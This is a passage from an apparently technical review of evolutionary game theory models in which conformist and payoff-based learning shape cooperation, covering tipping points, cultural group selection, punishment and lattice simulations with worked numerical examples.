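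In the public goods game, the payoff term is again a constant. Write A for tanh(β_P cδ/2), the strength of the pull towards defection, and B for tanh(β_C/2), the strength of conformity when everyone agrees. Full cooperation is stable when

α > A/(A + B),

and the tipping point solves tanh(β_C(2x* − 1)/2) = A(1 − α)/α. The right-hand side is positive, so x* is above one half, as before. With r = 3.75 and c = 1, the numbers are as follows.

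| β_P | β_C | Critical α | x* at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.53 | none, cooperation always dies out |

In the table, raising the steepness β_C from 2 to 20 makes conformists react to the slightest majority and moves the tipping point close to one half. But B can't exceed 1, so the critical α falls only from 0.14 to 0.11. If conformist updates are rarer than that, it makes no difference how strongly people conform.

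A steep response to payoffs does much more damage to cooperation. When a cooperator meets a defector whose payoff is 0.25 higher, it copies the defector 56 per cent of the time at β_P = 1 and 92 per cent of the time at β_P = 10. At β_P = 10, nearly half of all updates must be conformist to sustain cooperation.

The rows for (1, 2) and (10, 20) have the same tipping point when α = 0.5, because only the ratio of the steepnesses matters when the weights are equal. The tipping points differ at other weights. If 30 per cent of updates are conformist, the population with β_P = 1 and β_C = 2 keeps cooperation when it starts above 65 per cent, whereas the one with β_P = 10 and β_C = 20 loses it wherever it starts. An experiment that estimated only the ratio of the steepnesses, and not the weight, could not distinguish the two cases.

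### Four outcomes in two-player games

In two-player games the payoff gap usually varies with x, and so there are more possibilities. Peña and colleagues work them out by considering the two ends of the range. A few cooperators among defectors can spread if their payoff advantage outweighs conformity, which happens when α is below

α_D = (S − P)/(θ + S − P).

A few defectors among cooperators can spread when α is below

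α_C = (T − R)/(θ + T − R).

These two conditions produce four cases:

| | Defectors can invade (α < α_C) | Defectors can't invade (α > α_C) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators can invade (α < α_D)** | The strategies coexist | Cooperation takes over from any start |
| **Cooperators can't invade (α > α_D)** | Defection takes over from any start | Bistability |

In the prisoner's dilemma, S is below P, so cooperators can never invade and only the bottom row applies. Peña and colleagues use a simplified version with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, where b is between 1 and 2. Full cooperation is stable when α exceeds (b − 1)/(2b − 1), which is 0.25 for b = 1.5 and a third for b = 2. At α = 0.5, the tipping point is 60 per cent for b = 1.5 and 67 per cent for b = 2. The tipping point is above one half throughout the bistable region, so cooperators who start in the minority always die out, as in the public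 goods game. For the donation game, the critical α works out as c/(b + 2c), or 0.2 if the benefit is three times the cost.

The snowdrift game is the only one of these in which conformity can produce all four outcomes. Let u be the cost of cooperating as a fraction of the benefit when both players cooperate. Peña and colleagues call this ratio r, but it is unrelated to the public goods multiplier. Without conformity, a fraction 1 − u of the population cooperates. The critical values are α_D = (1 − u)/2 and α_C = u/(1 + 2u).

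When cooperating takes little sacrifice (u = 0.2), 80 per cent of the population cooperates without conformity and 91 per cent does at α = 0.1. Between α = 0.14 and α = 0.4, everyone eventually cooperates, whatever the starting mix, and above 0.4 the game is bistable. When cooperating takes a large sacrifice (u = 0.8), 20 per cent cooperates without conformity and 13 per cent does at α = 0.05. Everyone eventually defects when α is between 0.1 and 0.31, and above 0.31 the game is bistable. Conformity favours the strategy that is already more common at the mixed rest point, so it helps cooperation when u is below one half and harms it when u is above one half.

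A cooperating minority can even win in the snowdrift game when α is large. With u = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the tipping point is 29 per cent cooperators. Conformity works against cooperators whenever they make up less than half the population, but above the tipping point they still gain because the high payoff from shovelling snow when few others do it outweighs the pull of the majority.

Fernandes (2021), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation under Different Learning Rules*, found the same change in a finite population of 50 people playing a snowdrift game in groups of ten. As conformist updates became more frequent, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors gave way to two stable extremes, with the dividing line at exactly one half when all updates were conformist. Fernandes concludes that conformity "will always promote a coordination dynamics". Conformity does always favour coordination,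 but whether it is strong enough to change the outcome depends on the critical values, and Fernandes notes that this takes a considerable share of conformist updates. Aurachman and Punzo (2025), in *Strategy diffusion and conformity in evolutionary dynamics on general networks*, combined replicator dynamics and conformity with a model of how information spreads. In their public goods game, social dilemmas end in full cooperation or full defection, while a snowdrift version settles on a mixture.

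### One update that uses both kinds of information

So far each update has been either conformist or payoff-based. A person might instead consider a new behaviour only after seeing enough people adopt it, and then compare payoffs. Sociologists call the need for several exposures complex contagion. *Social learning with complex contagion* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2024) models this process. A player meets a sample of others and considers switching only if the other strategy's share of the sample exceeds a threshold, drawn at random each time. The player then decides by the Fermi rule. An exponent γ sets the distribution of thresholds. At γ = 1 all thresholds are equally likely and the model reduces to the replicator equation. A larger γ makes high thresholds more common.

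At γ = 2 their equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(2x − 1) + w(π_C − π_D)],

where w is the strength of the response to payoffs. This has the same form as the combined equation, although here the two influences multiply within a single decision and there they alternate between decisions. In the donation game the tipping point is (1 + wc)/2, again always above one half. With wc = 0.25 it is 62.5 per cent.

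The models differ when conformity is weak. A small α leaves full cooperation unstable, but in this model any γ above 1 makes it stable as long as wc is below 1. The tipping point may be very high. For example, with γ = 1.1 and wc = 0.25, cooperation survives only if more than 99.4 per cent of the population cooperates. At that level, a cooperator rarely sees enough defectors to consider switching, whereas a lone defector sees almost only cooperators. The condition on wc comes from a linear approximation of the Fermi rule. With the full logistic function, a tipping point exists whatever the cost of cooperation.

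Values of γ below 1 represent anticonformity, which can maintain a minority of cooperators among free riders in the donation game, whereas conformity can't. With γ = 1/2 and wc = 0.25, the population settles at 26 per cent cooperators from any starting mix of cooperators and free riders. Low thresholds allow a rare behaviour to attract more imitators than its share of the population would suggest, which offsets its lower payoff.

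### Populations divided into conformists and payoff-followers

Szolnoki and Perc model a population in which a fraction ρ of players always conform and the rest always follow payoffs. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, they expect everyone to end up defecting if ρ is below one half. If ρ is above one half, they expect the conformists to all settle on one strategy, with an equal chance of either, and cooperation to average 0.5ρ.

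This assumes that the conformists are equally likely to settle on cooperation or defection. But the payoff-followers begin switching to defection right away, and if they create a majority of defectors before the conformists have settled, the conformists become more likely to defect. Whether this happens depends on how many people each conformist observes.

If payoffs matter enough, a payoff-following cooperator who meets a defector always switches, and the reverse never happens. In the first case, conformists see the whole population and join the larger side. If cooperators start at 51 per cent, every conformist who updates becomes a cooperator. About half of the conformists start as defectors, so cooperators initially gain about ρ/2 per unit of time from conformists and lose about (1 − ρ)/4 from payoff-followers. When ρ is above one half, the gain exceeds the loss and cooperators keep their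 majority. Eventually all the conformists cooperate and all the payoff-followers defect, so x = ρ. If cooperators start at 49 per cent, everyone ends up defecting. A random start is equally likely to fall on either side, so the average is 0.5ρ, which agrees with Szolnoki and Perc.

The answer changes if each conformist sees only four random players, the number of neighbours on their lattice. A conformist then cooperates with probability 3x² − 2x³, the threshold rule for four neighbours. When 51 per cent of players cooperate, a conformist who updates cooperates only 51.5 per cent of the time. From an even start, the payoff-followers push cooperation below one half, and the conformists start switching to defection too. In a large population, cooperation falls to zero for every ρ below 1, unless the payoff-followers are so few that their effect is smaller than the random imbalance at the start.

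A better start helps only if conformists are very numerous. Once all the payoff-followers have defected, any lasting level of cooperation must satisfy x = ρ(3x² − 2x³). Dividing by x and rearranging gives

2x² − 3x + 1/ρ = 0,

which has a solution only when ρ is at least 8/9. With 95 per cent conformists, cooperation can last at 94 per cent as long as it stays above 56 per cent while the payoff-followers are defecting. With 80 per cent conformists, it can't last at all.

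When everyone uses both rules and the response to payoffs is equally steep, full cooperation becomes stable once more than half the updates are conformist. At α = 0.6, the tipping point is 83 per cent cooperators. When 60 per cent of players are instead fixed conformists who each look at four others, the share of conformist updates is the same, but cooperation disappears from any start that includes some defectors. A player who uses both rules and has defected for a higher payoff may return to cooperating at the next conformist update. Fixed payoff-followers never return, so they remain a permanent minority of defectors who keep appearing in the conformists' samples.

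Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, prove more general results for populations in which each individual's type is fixed. Conformists adopt a strategy once its share of the whole population exceeds a personal threshold, nonconformists adopt it while its share is below a personal threshold, and imitators copy the highest earners. In one possible resting state, conformists keep a strategy that every imitator has dropped. If only conformists use that strategy, this state requires their share of the population to exceed their threshold. For a threshold of one half, this is the ρ > 1/2 condition above.

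Aghaeeyan and Ramazi also ask whether such a population settles down. A finite one may not, because some players can keep changing their minds in response to each other. In their example, 100 people can book or cancel a free flu shot, and 69 of them are imitators, 19 are nonconformists and 12 are conformists. The share of people with a booking fluctuates, but the swings are smaller with 200 people and smaller again with 400. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that the swings vanish as the population grows. Big, persistent swings in cooperation in a large, well-mixed community would therefore need another explanation, such as a change in policy.

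Dividing the population into conformists and payoff-followers can also preserve variety in strategies. Molleman and colleagues point out that in a snowdrift game, the conformists may all adopt the common strategy while the payoff-followers profit by adopting the rare one. When everyone uses both rules, a run of conformist updates can eliminate the rare strategy, and average payoffs may fall as a result.

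The outcome also depends on who copies whom. Fernandes divided 100 players equally between conformists and payoff-followers in the group snowdrift game, then varied how readily players copied those of the other type. Both extremes remained stable when players strongly preferred to copy their own type. When they copied only their own type, the tipping point disappeared and the population moved to a highly cooperative state. The conformists still responded to how common each strategy was in the whole population, so the payoff-followers, who had good reason to cooperate in this game, could tip the majority towards cooperation. Fernandes found that the same process could make defection dominant in other games.

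### A payoff-free boundary

*Conformity-driven social learning acts as a topological disruptor*, a 2026 preprint, models payoff-driven individual learners and conformist social learners in one dynamical system. In snowdrift-type games, strong enough conformity removes the stable mixture of cooperators and defectors and pushes the population toward full cooperation or full defection. This agrees with the shift from coexistence to bistability in Peña and colleagues' analysis, although the preprint models the two kinds of learner separately.

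The preprint reports that once there are enough social learners, there are stable states in which the two kinds of learners behave differently. In the "Social Trap", conformists keep cooperating even though free riding would give them a higher payoff. This keeps the public good supplied, but the name reflects the preprint's emphasis on people stuck with a choice that is against their own interest. In the "Social Drag", conformity holds back cooperative pioneers. The boundary at which these states appear does not depend on the payoffs.

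The divided population above shows how that last result can come about. Once every payoff-follower has defected, raising the reward for defection can't turn any more of them into defectors, and the conformists ignore the reward. The condition for cooperation to last is then ρ > 1/2 if conformists see everyone and ρ ≥ 8/9 if they see four people, and neither threshold depends on r, c or δ. Payoffs still affect which state a population reaches, because they determine how quickly the payoff-followers defect and whether the conformists see a cooperative majority in the meantime.

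The preprint presents its findings as a rigorous explanation of extreme polarisation in modern societies, which is a much larger claim than the mathematics supports. The model shows that a society of fixed conformists and fixed payoff-followers could polarise in this way. Only data on real people can show whether they divide into such types and how many others they observe before deciding.

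## Conformity within and between groups

In a single well-mixed population, conformity can protect a cooperative majority above the tipping point, but it never helps a cooperative minority to grow. People live in many groups, though, and a group that happens to start above the tipping point could end up cooperating while its neighbours don't. If cooperative groups then grow faster, win wars or attract imitators, cooperation can spread even though free riders earn more than cooperators inside every group. Theorists call this process cultural group selection. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed much of the theory, and they give conformity a major role in it. Henrich (2004) argues in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation* that genetic theories can't explain how much people help others or how that help varies.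 Molleman and colleagues tested conformity's role and concluded that conformity hinders cooperation.

### Why groups stay different

Groups can compete over their norms only if the norms differ, but migration and intermarriage keep reducing the differences. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, illustrate the problem with two neighbouring cultures that disagree about the right bride price. In each generation, 95 per cent of people learn from their own culture and 5 per cent from the other. If everyone copies at random, the gap between the percentages who favour a given price starts at 100 points and shrinks by 10 per cent each generation, so only a tenth of it is left after 22 generations. (Henrich and Boyd give the rate as 5 per cent, but it is 10 because both cultures change.)

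If the same people follow Boyd and Richerson's rule with D = 0.5, conformity pushes each culture back towards its own majority in each generation, while mixing makes the two cultures more alike. These effects balance when 87 per cent of one culture and 13 per cent of the other hold the first view, and the difference then lasts indefinitely. If D is below a third, mixing is the stronger effect, and the slightest imbalance leaves both cultures with the same bride price.

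Bride price is an easy case because neither view needs a higher payoff than the other. A cooperative group also has to withstand free riding. In the five-player public goods game with r = 3.75 and α = 0.5, a group can stay cooperative despite a steady inflow of defectors if they replace less than about 3.5 per cent of its members per unit of time. At α = 0.8 the limit is about 8.8 per cent. With payoff-based imitation alone, cooperation disappears even without immigrants.

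These calculations assume that newcomers learn from the local majority. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* treats conformity as the most plausible way for migrants to adopt local customs, but notes a lack of empirical research on how individual migrants change their beliefs.

In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) mainly emphasise the speed of cultural change. A new norm can take over a group in less than a generation, whereas natural selection on genes is usually weak compared with migration between neighbouring groups. Large human groups can therefore keep different customs while remaining genetically similar. They think conformity helps keep norms in place, along with reciprocity, reputation and punishment. These forces can stabilise spiteful or wasteful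 norms too, so the theory needs competition between groups to explain why helpful ones are common.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, describe three ways that competition between groups can spread a cooperative norm. Cooperative groups produce more and can support faster population growth. They can also field and supply larger armies. Finally, people in poorer groups may see that their neighbours are better off and copy what they do. Conformity makes this third process much harder because it depends on changing the minds of people who live among defectors, whereas the first two spread the norm along with the people who already hold it.

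### Punishing those who fail to punish

A cooperative norm has to be stable inside one group before it can spread to others. Henrich and Boyd don't think conformity alone can usually keep it stable. In their public goods game, a contributor gets back none of the cost C, so δ = 1 and full cooperation requires a conformity weight above one half. They consider that implausible, because such a conformist population would never adopt a useful new practice.

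Punishment may help sustain cooperation, but people who punish end up worse off than those who cooperate and leave the punishing to others, whom theorists call second-order free riders. Henrich and Boyd argue that these free riders have very little advantage once nearly everyone cooperates, because there is hardly anyone to punish.

In their model, players contribute or defect at stage 0. At stage 1, punishers each pay φ to impose a loss of ρ on every defector. At stage 2, punishers do the same to anyone who failed to punish at stage 1, and so on up to some last stage. People learn their behaviour at each stage as a separate trait. Even well-meaning players make mistakes with a small probability e.

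Suppose that everyone intends to cooperate and punish. At stage 1, a punisher in a group of N has to punish about Ne people who defected by mistake, at a total cost of Neφ. Punishment at stage 2 is needed only when one person mistakenly defects and another mistakenly fails to punish them, so the cost falls to about (Ne)²φ. Each further stage multiplies the cost by Ne, which is below 1 if mistakes are rare. The effect of conformity doesn't shrink, so at some stage even very weak conformity outweighs the saving from not punishing.

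Conformity has to stabilise punishment only at the last stage. If punishment at stage 3 is stable, anyone who fails to punish at stage 2 gets a lower payoff, so payoff-based imitation favours punishing at stage 2. That makes punishing at stage 1 worthwhile, which in turn makes contributing worthwhile.

The table shows the sizes involved for a group of 20 with e = 0.01, C = 1, φ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8.

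| Last stage | Costly behaviour at that stage | Payoff lost by doing it | Conformity weight needed, Henrich and Boyd's scale | Conformity weight needed, θ = C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contributing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Punishing defectors | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Punishing those who failed to punish at stage 1 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| 3 | Punishing those who failed to punish at stage 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |

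The two right-hand columns differ because of the payoff scale θ. Henrich and Boyd divide the payoff gap at each stage by the largest gap possible at that stage. From stage 1 on, the largest gap is the loss from punishment by the whole group, about 16 here, so a gap of 0.04 has little effect. If θ stays at C throughout, the weights are about 16 times higher. They still fall quickly from stage to stage, so the argument still holds, but "very weak" conformity refers to different weights on the two scales.

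Group size matters more. In a group of 100 with a 2 per cent error rate, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one person defects by mistake. The cost of punishing then falls by only 13 per cent from one stage to the next, so a very weak conformist tendency would need many stages to outweigh it. It is also doubtful that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers. Henrich and Boyd object to theories that require an infinite series of such stages, but theirs needs only a finite one.

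The threat of punishment can sustain cooperation even when the penalty is smaller than what a defector saves by not cooperating. If punishment by everyone would take back 80 per cent of that saving, a conformity weight above one sixth makes up the difference. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this might explain why Americans pay more tax than the expected penalties would justify, and why people bother to vote.

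Universal defection without punishment is also stable in this model. The model does not explain how a group moves from that state to cooperation, so Henrich and Boyd rely on chance fluctuations followed by competition between groups.

### War between groups of conformists

*When in Rome, do as the Romans do* (Guzmán, Rodríguez-Sickert and Rowthorn, 2007) simulates 128 groups of 64 people. Each person defects, cooperates, or cooperates and punishes defectors. Each is also born either an imitator, who copies others based on their payoffs, or a conformist, who always plays the most common strategy in the group. Children inherit their learning rule, so the share of conformists can change over generations.

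Every year the groups pair up at random, and each pair goes to war with probability 0.015, so a group fights about once in 67 years. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win. If 10 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other defect, the first wins 75 per cent of the time. The winners then double in number and fill both territories. At the start, 127 groups consist of payoff-based imitators who defect, and one consists of conformists who cooperate and punish.

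Guzmán and colleagues compared four versions of the model over 2,000 simulated years. With neither conformity nor punishment, only small groups reached moderate cooperation. Conformity alone raised cooperation and made it possible in much larger groups. With both conformity and punishment, cooperation was very high and even increased with group size, in groups of up to 1,024. It stayed high when they halved the rate of war or raised migration fivefold.

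In the version of the model with punishment but no conformity, being punished lowers an individual's payoff by up to 0.8 and cooperating lowers it by 0.2, so defectors do worse than cooperators as long as punishers make up more than a quarter of the group. But whenever someone tries defecting, punishers lose some of their payoff by punishing and other cooperators don't, so the share of punishers falls slightly. Eventually it drops below a quarter and defectors take over. Conformists prevent this decline because they keep punishing as long as punishment is the most common strategy. A conformist defector who moves into such a group also adopts the majority strategy at once, which saves everyone the cost of punishment.

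Large groups do better because random events rarely change which strategy is most common. In a group of eight, a couple of people trying something new might be enough to change it, and the conformists would then follow them. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) found in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* that a minority who internalise the group's norms can strengthen both group selection and punishment, so not everyone has to conform.

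The result depends on the simulation's starting conditions and on how groups spread. One group consists of cooperative conformists from the first year, and when it wins a war, its members spread together and remain the majority. Cooperation can therefore spread without a lone cooperator having to win over a group of defectors.

### Takeover in a group of thirty

Molleman and colleagues first studied a single group of 30 people playing a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0. Both kinds of update follow the logistic rules, with steepnesses β_P = 1 and β_C = 2. Nobody invents a new strategy, so eventually everyone in the group cooperates or everyone defects.

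They plotted how the probability that cooperation takes over depends on the number of cooperators at the start. The table gives values calculated from their formulas. In the last column, random updates replace the conformist ones, so a player switches half the time whatever the other player does.

| Cooperators at the start | If strategy made no difference | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | Half the updates random |
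|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.005% | 0.008% | 0.002% | 0.22% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 27% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 67% | 3.1% | 32% | 73% | 19% |
| 25 | 83% | 16% | 68% | 96% | 42% |
| 29 | 97% | 69% | 94% | 99.8% | 84% |

Without conformity, cooperation is less likely to take over a group than it would be by pure chance, whatever the starting number of cooperators. Even 29 cooperators lose to a single defector about a third of the time. As α rises, the curve becomes S-shaped, almost flat while cooperators are few, steep in the middle, and almost flat again near the top. At α = 0.25, cooperation still does worse than chance from every starting number, and far worse unless nearly everyone already cooperates. At α = 0.5, it does better than chance when the group starts with 19 or more cooperators. This is the finite-group version of the tipping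 point, except that some groups now cross it by chance, in both directions.

The first row matters most for the origin of cooperation. A lone cooperator has almost no prospects under any of the three conformity weights, but its prospects are worse with half conformist updating than with none, and about a hundred times worse than with half random updating. The conformist pull is strongest against lone cooperators, who would have to start any cooperative group. When a lone cooperator meets a defector and half the updates are conformist, the cooperator switches to defection 71 per cent of the time and the defector switches to cooperation 29 per cent of the time. With payoff-based copying alone, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent.

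### Many groups and the random-copying benchmark

Next, Molleman and colleagues divide 1,000 people into 10 to 200 groups, with 100 to 5 people in each. One person cooperates at the start. Occasionally, two people from different groups compare payoffs, and one may copy the other. These meetings are so rare that a newly introduced strategy has either taken over the group or vanished before the next one. Conformity plays no part in them. Because members of a fully cooperative group earn 0.6 each and members of a defecting group earn 0.2, people tend to copy cooperators from other groups.

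In these simulations, cooperation was generally more likely to take over the whole population when conformity was more frequent. But more frequent conformity also meant fewer payoff-based updates, which destroy cooperation within a group. To isolate the effect of following the majority, Molleman and colleagues replaced conformist updates with random ones at the same frequency. Compared with this benchmark, conformity lowered the chance of cooperation across the whole range of group sizes and conformity weights.

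The paper's text gives the steepness of conformity in this comparison as β_C = 5, but the figure caption gives 1. Calculating the within-group step for groups of five, with half the updates not based on payoffs, shows how much the choice between these values matters.

| Copying inside a group of five | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| All payoff-based | 10.4% | 34.6% |
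| Half random | 14.8% | 26.9% |
| Half conformist, β_C = 1 | 12.0% | 22.0% |
| Half conformist, β_C = 5 | 6.2% | 12.3% |

At β_C = 1, conformity does better than payoff-based copying but worse than random copying. At β_C = 5, a lone cooperator does worse than without conformity. Conformity does worse than the benchmark at both values, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main conclusion, but it leaves the size of the effect unclear.

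Boyd and colleagues emphasise the right-hand column. Conformity protects cooperative groups well. At β_C = 5, a lone defector takes over less than half as often as under random copying. But conformity protects defecting groups just as well. Under payoff-based copying alone, a lone defector is 3.3 times as likely to take over a group as a lone cooperator is. Random updates reduce this ratio to 1.8, and conformist updates reduce it to 1.8 or 2.0, depending on β_C. Conformity therefore gives cooperative groups no better odds against defecting ones than random copying does, and it makes the first cooperative group harder to create.

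Cooperation did best when the population was divided into many small groups, with or without conformity. Chance alone can spread cooperation from one member to everyone in a group of five, but practically never in a group of 100.

Molleman and colleagues list several limits of their model. Everyone uses the same mixture of learning rules, and nobody follows a leader or teacher. Players can't adopt a mixed strategy such as cooperating 60 per cent of the time. The model also leaves out other benefits that conformity might bring. Members of a group with shared habits may find it easier to trust one another and settle disputes, and newcomers may gain by adopting customs that suit the place. Either benefit could make conformity more helpful to cooperation than these results suggest.

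### Arriving singly or in numbers

Molleman and colleagues also point to a more detailed simulation study with several kinds of group selection. In that study, conformity promoted cooperation when groups could replace other groups, but cooperation couldn't evolve when cooperators had to spread one at a time from group to group. This fits the models above, since a winning group in Guzmán and colleagues' wars occupies new territory with its majority intact, whereas a single convert in Molleman and colleagues' meetings has to persuade everyone else.

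Henrich and Boyd cite a model by Boyd and Richerson in which a beneficial norm spreads from a single group because people in neighbouring groups keep copying the better-off group. If enough of them do so at once, they can push their own group past the tipping point.

A simple extension of the public goods equation shows how many are needed. Suppose that each defector in a defecting group picks up cooperation from a cooperative neighbouring group at a steady rate ι, and that the neighbouring group is unaffected. With δ = 0.25 and α = 0.5,

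dx/dt = (1 − x)[x(x − 0.625) + ι].

The first term in the square brackets is the local pull back to defection, which is strongest when about 31 per cent of the group cooperates. If ι is above 0.098, the outside influence is stronger than this pull at every level of cooperation, and the whole group ends up cooperating. At lower values of ι, cooperation gets stuck at a low level.

| Rate of outside influence ι | All local updates payoff-based | Half random | Half conformist |
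|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% cooperate | 40% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 40% cooperate | 80% | 100% |

So conformity gives the worst result for cooperation when outside influence is weak, as Molleman and colleagues assumed, and the best when it is strong. Its effect could differ between societies, depending on how often people copy members of neighbouring groups.

### When groups keep re-forming

Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, had reached a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, people form new groups at random every generation. Helpers bear a cost, and the rest of their group shares the benefit. Some people learn by copying group members, and the others keep the behaviour they got from their parents. The copiers follow the same formula as in Kunst and Mesoudi, applied to the share of helpers in their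 group, with an exponent f for the strength of conformity.

The population began with 20 per cent helpers and 20 per cent copiers in groups of five, and the benefit of helping was 100 times its cost. Helping spread when copying was unbiased (f = 1) and died out when it was strongly conformist (f = 5). At 20 per cent helpers, only 6 per cent of randomly formed groups of five have a helping majority. A conformist learner who joins a random group therefore takes up helping only about 8 per cent of the time, so each round of learning reduces helping far more than the cost does.

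Unbiased copying helps cooperation evolve because it makes group members alike without favouring either behaviour. Biologists use the term relatedness for how well one person's behaviour predicts that of others in the group. The higher it is, the more the benefits of helping go to other helpers. Copying a leader promotes cooperation even more. If a fraction p of each large group copies the same randomly chosen leader, relatedness is about p², however large the group. Helping can then spread when its cost is less than p² times the benefit. If half the group copies the leader, for example, the cost must be less than a quarter of the benefit. Lehmann and Feldman conclude that helping norms are more likely to come from copying leaders than from copying whatever is popular.

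Boyd and colleagues replied that groups which dissolve every generation can't keep any norm of their own, however strong conformity is, so the model's assumptions rule out the main step of their argument. They raised a related objection to *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping* (Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, 2008), in which learning is weak compared with the movement of ideas between groups.

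One simulation has 500 groups of 100 people and two norms, each of which gives higher payoffs once it is common in a group. At the start, half the groups follow one norm and half the other. People learn from someone in another group 2 per cent of the time. When they respond weakly to payoffs, relatedness falls to about 0.2. When the response is 50 times as strong, relatedness settles at about 0.8, because the local norm quickly replaces ideas from other groups.

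This answers the objection about persistence, but the simulation contains no conformist learning, and neither norm lowers its followers' payoffs once it is common. Fast payoff-based learning does not help cooperation that lowers the cooperator's payoff unless something else, such as punishment or conformity, makes that cooperation locally stable. The simulation also begins with groups that are already uniform, so it does not explain how the first cooperative group forms.

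The two sides' claims fit together in a simple model of altruism. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (2021) begins with Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads when c < b × relatedness. Let people in the donation game meet their own type with an extra probability a, and otherwise meet at random. A helper then earns ab − c more than a defector, whatever the value of x. Add conformity with weight α and the payoff scale θ = b + c used earlier. Rare helpers can now spread only if

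ab > c + αθ/(1 − α),

while common helpers resist defectors if

ab > c − αθ/(1 − α).

With b = 3 and c = 1, both conditions require assortment, a, to exceed 1/3 when there is no conformity. If a tenth of the updates are conformist, this threshold rises to 0.48 for rare helpers and falls to 0.19 for common ones. Anticonformity, represented by a negative D in Denton, Liberman and Feldman's model, lowers the threshold for rare helpers and raises it for common ones.

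### Do real groups behave this way?

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) tested the theory that norms of cooperation evolved through competition between culturally different groups, using 759 people from nine clans in four pastoral ethnic groups in Kenya. If the theory is right, people should cooperate more readily with outsiders whose culture resembles their own, and the study found that they did. This supports group selection on cultural differences but doesn't identify what keeps the cultures different, since conformity, punishment and reputation could each produce the same pattern. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, adds that cultural adaptations often work through reputation, reciprocity and kinship, which makes group selection hard to treat as a separate explanation.

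Natsumeda, Yokota and Nakanishi (2023), in *Can Conformity Bias Transcend Domain Specificity Under Social Dilemma Situations?*, tested for conformity directly. In an online study, they asked 159 people whether they would cooperate in 14 everyday dilemmas, such as recycling and giving blood, if none, three, six or all of nine other group members did. The average rates of cooperation were 48, 56, 65 and 74 per cent, which is close to a straight line. The estimate of D, the strength of conformity, was 0.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.12. People cooperated more when more of the others did, but they weren't disproportionately likely to follow the majority.

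In the bride price example, D had to exceed a third for the two cultures to stay apart, so conformity could not keep them apart at a value this low. However, people were responding to imagined situations that involved no rival group. Conformity might still have come to affect cooperation if people first evolved to conform for other reasons, as *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* proposes.

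## How conformity protects clusters of cooperators on lattices

In models with separate groups, conformity protects whatever norm a group already has. On a square lattice, each player's four neighbours act as a small group, and these groups overlap. A cooperator can therefore be in a local majority even when cooperators are rare overall.

If a solid block of 20 by 20 players cooperates on a 100 by 100 lattice and everyone else defects, x is 4 per cent. In a well-mixed population with the same x, a conformist who looked at four random players would cooperate only about 0.5 per cent of the time. On the lattice, 396 of the 400 cooperators have at least three cooperating neighbours, so conformists among them keep cooperating. The barrier of one half still applies, but to each player's four neighbours rather than to the whole population.

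The other four cooperators stand at the corners of the block, each with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. If everyone follows the majority and tosses a coin in a tie, each corner player defects with probability one half when it updates, so the block loses about two players per round, where a round gives each player one update on average. Its outline soon becomes irregular, but it always has four more outward corners than inward ones, so the loss stays at about two per round and the block disappears after roughly 200 rounds. Conformity alone delays the end of an isolated cluster but can't spread it past its original edges, because a defector facing a straight edge has only one cooperating neighbour.

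### A lattice of conformists and payoff-followers

Szolnoki and Perc placed their mixture of conformists (a fraction ρ) and payoff-followers on such a lattice. The payoff-followers, who can make clusters grow, each compare their payoff with that of one random neighbour under the Fermi rule with steepness β = 10. The game is a weak prisoner's dilemma, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and temptation T above 1. It is weak because a player facing a defector gets nothing whether they cooperate or defect.

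Each player starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Szolnoki and Perc typically used 10,000 to 100,000 players, ran the simulations for up to 100,000 rounds and averaged 400 runs for each setting.

Without conformists, cooperation was highest at T = 1, where 64 per cent of players cooperated, and it vanished above T = 1.037. With a large enough share of conformists, cooperators dominated up to about T = 1.5. When everyone was a conformist, the lattice ended in full cooperation or full defection with equal probability, so cooperation averaged 50 per cent.

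Raising ρ, the share of conformists, therefore increases cooperation up to a point and then lowers it. This pattern is clearest at intermediate values of T. In a well-mixed population that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, conformists who each saw four random players almost never kept cooperation from dying out. On the lattice, players keep meeting the same neighbours, so a local majority can last.

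In one run, with T = 1.45 and 81 per cent conformists on a 100 by 100 lattice, defectors spread quickly at first and left only a small cluster of cooperators. The cluster had a smooth border and grew until cooperators held almost the entire lattice.

### Smooth borders

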